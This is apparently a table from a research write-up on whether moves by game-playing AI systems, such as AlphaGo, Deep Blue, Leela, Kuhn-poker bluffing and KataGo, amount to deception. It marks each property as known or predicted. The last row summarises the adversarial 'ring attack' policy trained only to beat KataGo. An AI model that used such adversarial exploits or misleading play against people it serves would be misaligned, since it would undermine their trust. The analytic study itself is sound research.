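| AlphaGo's Move 37 | **Known:** KataGo rates it about equal to other good moves | **Predicted:** still sound | **Predicted:** still sound if Lee knew AlphaGo's estimates | **Known:** mainly self-play, rewarded for winning | **Predicted:** the value network rated it highly |
| Deep Blue's rook move | **Known:** loses sooner than the check it had planned | **Predicted:** the bug can occur against anyone | **Predicted:** no change | **Known:** its calculation favoured a different move | **Known:** its engineers blame a bug |
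| Betting with the jack in Kuhn's poker | **Known:** part of the best policy if made one time in three | **Known:** gains if the queen always folds, loses if it always calls | **Known:** always loses two chips instead of one | **Predicted:** self-play leads to bluffing about one time in three | **Known:** the policy needs no representation of the opponent's belief |
| A trap by Leela at odds | **Known:** longer searches tend to reject such moves | **Known:** Leela's results are weaker in slow games | **Predicted:** fails if the opponent sees the refutation | **Known:** trained against an imitation of human players | **Predicted:** expects human mistakes, perhaps without representing beliefs |
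| The ring attack on KataGo | **Known:** fails against correct defence | **Known:** rarely beats other superhuman programs, loses to a novice | **Known:** more search saved KataGo in eight of ten positions | **Known:** rewarded only for beating KataGo | **Known:** predicts KataGo's moves; **predicted:** no general grasp of how to mislead |
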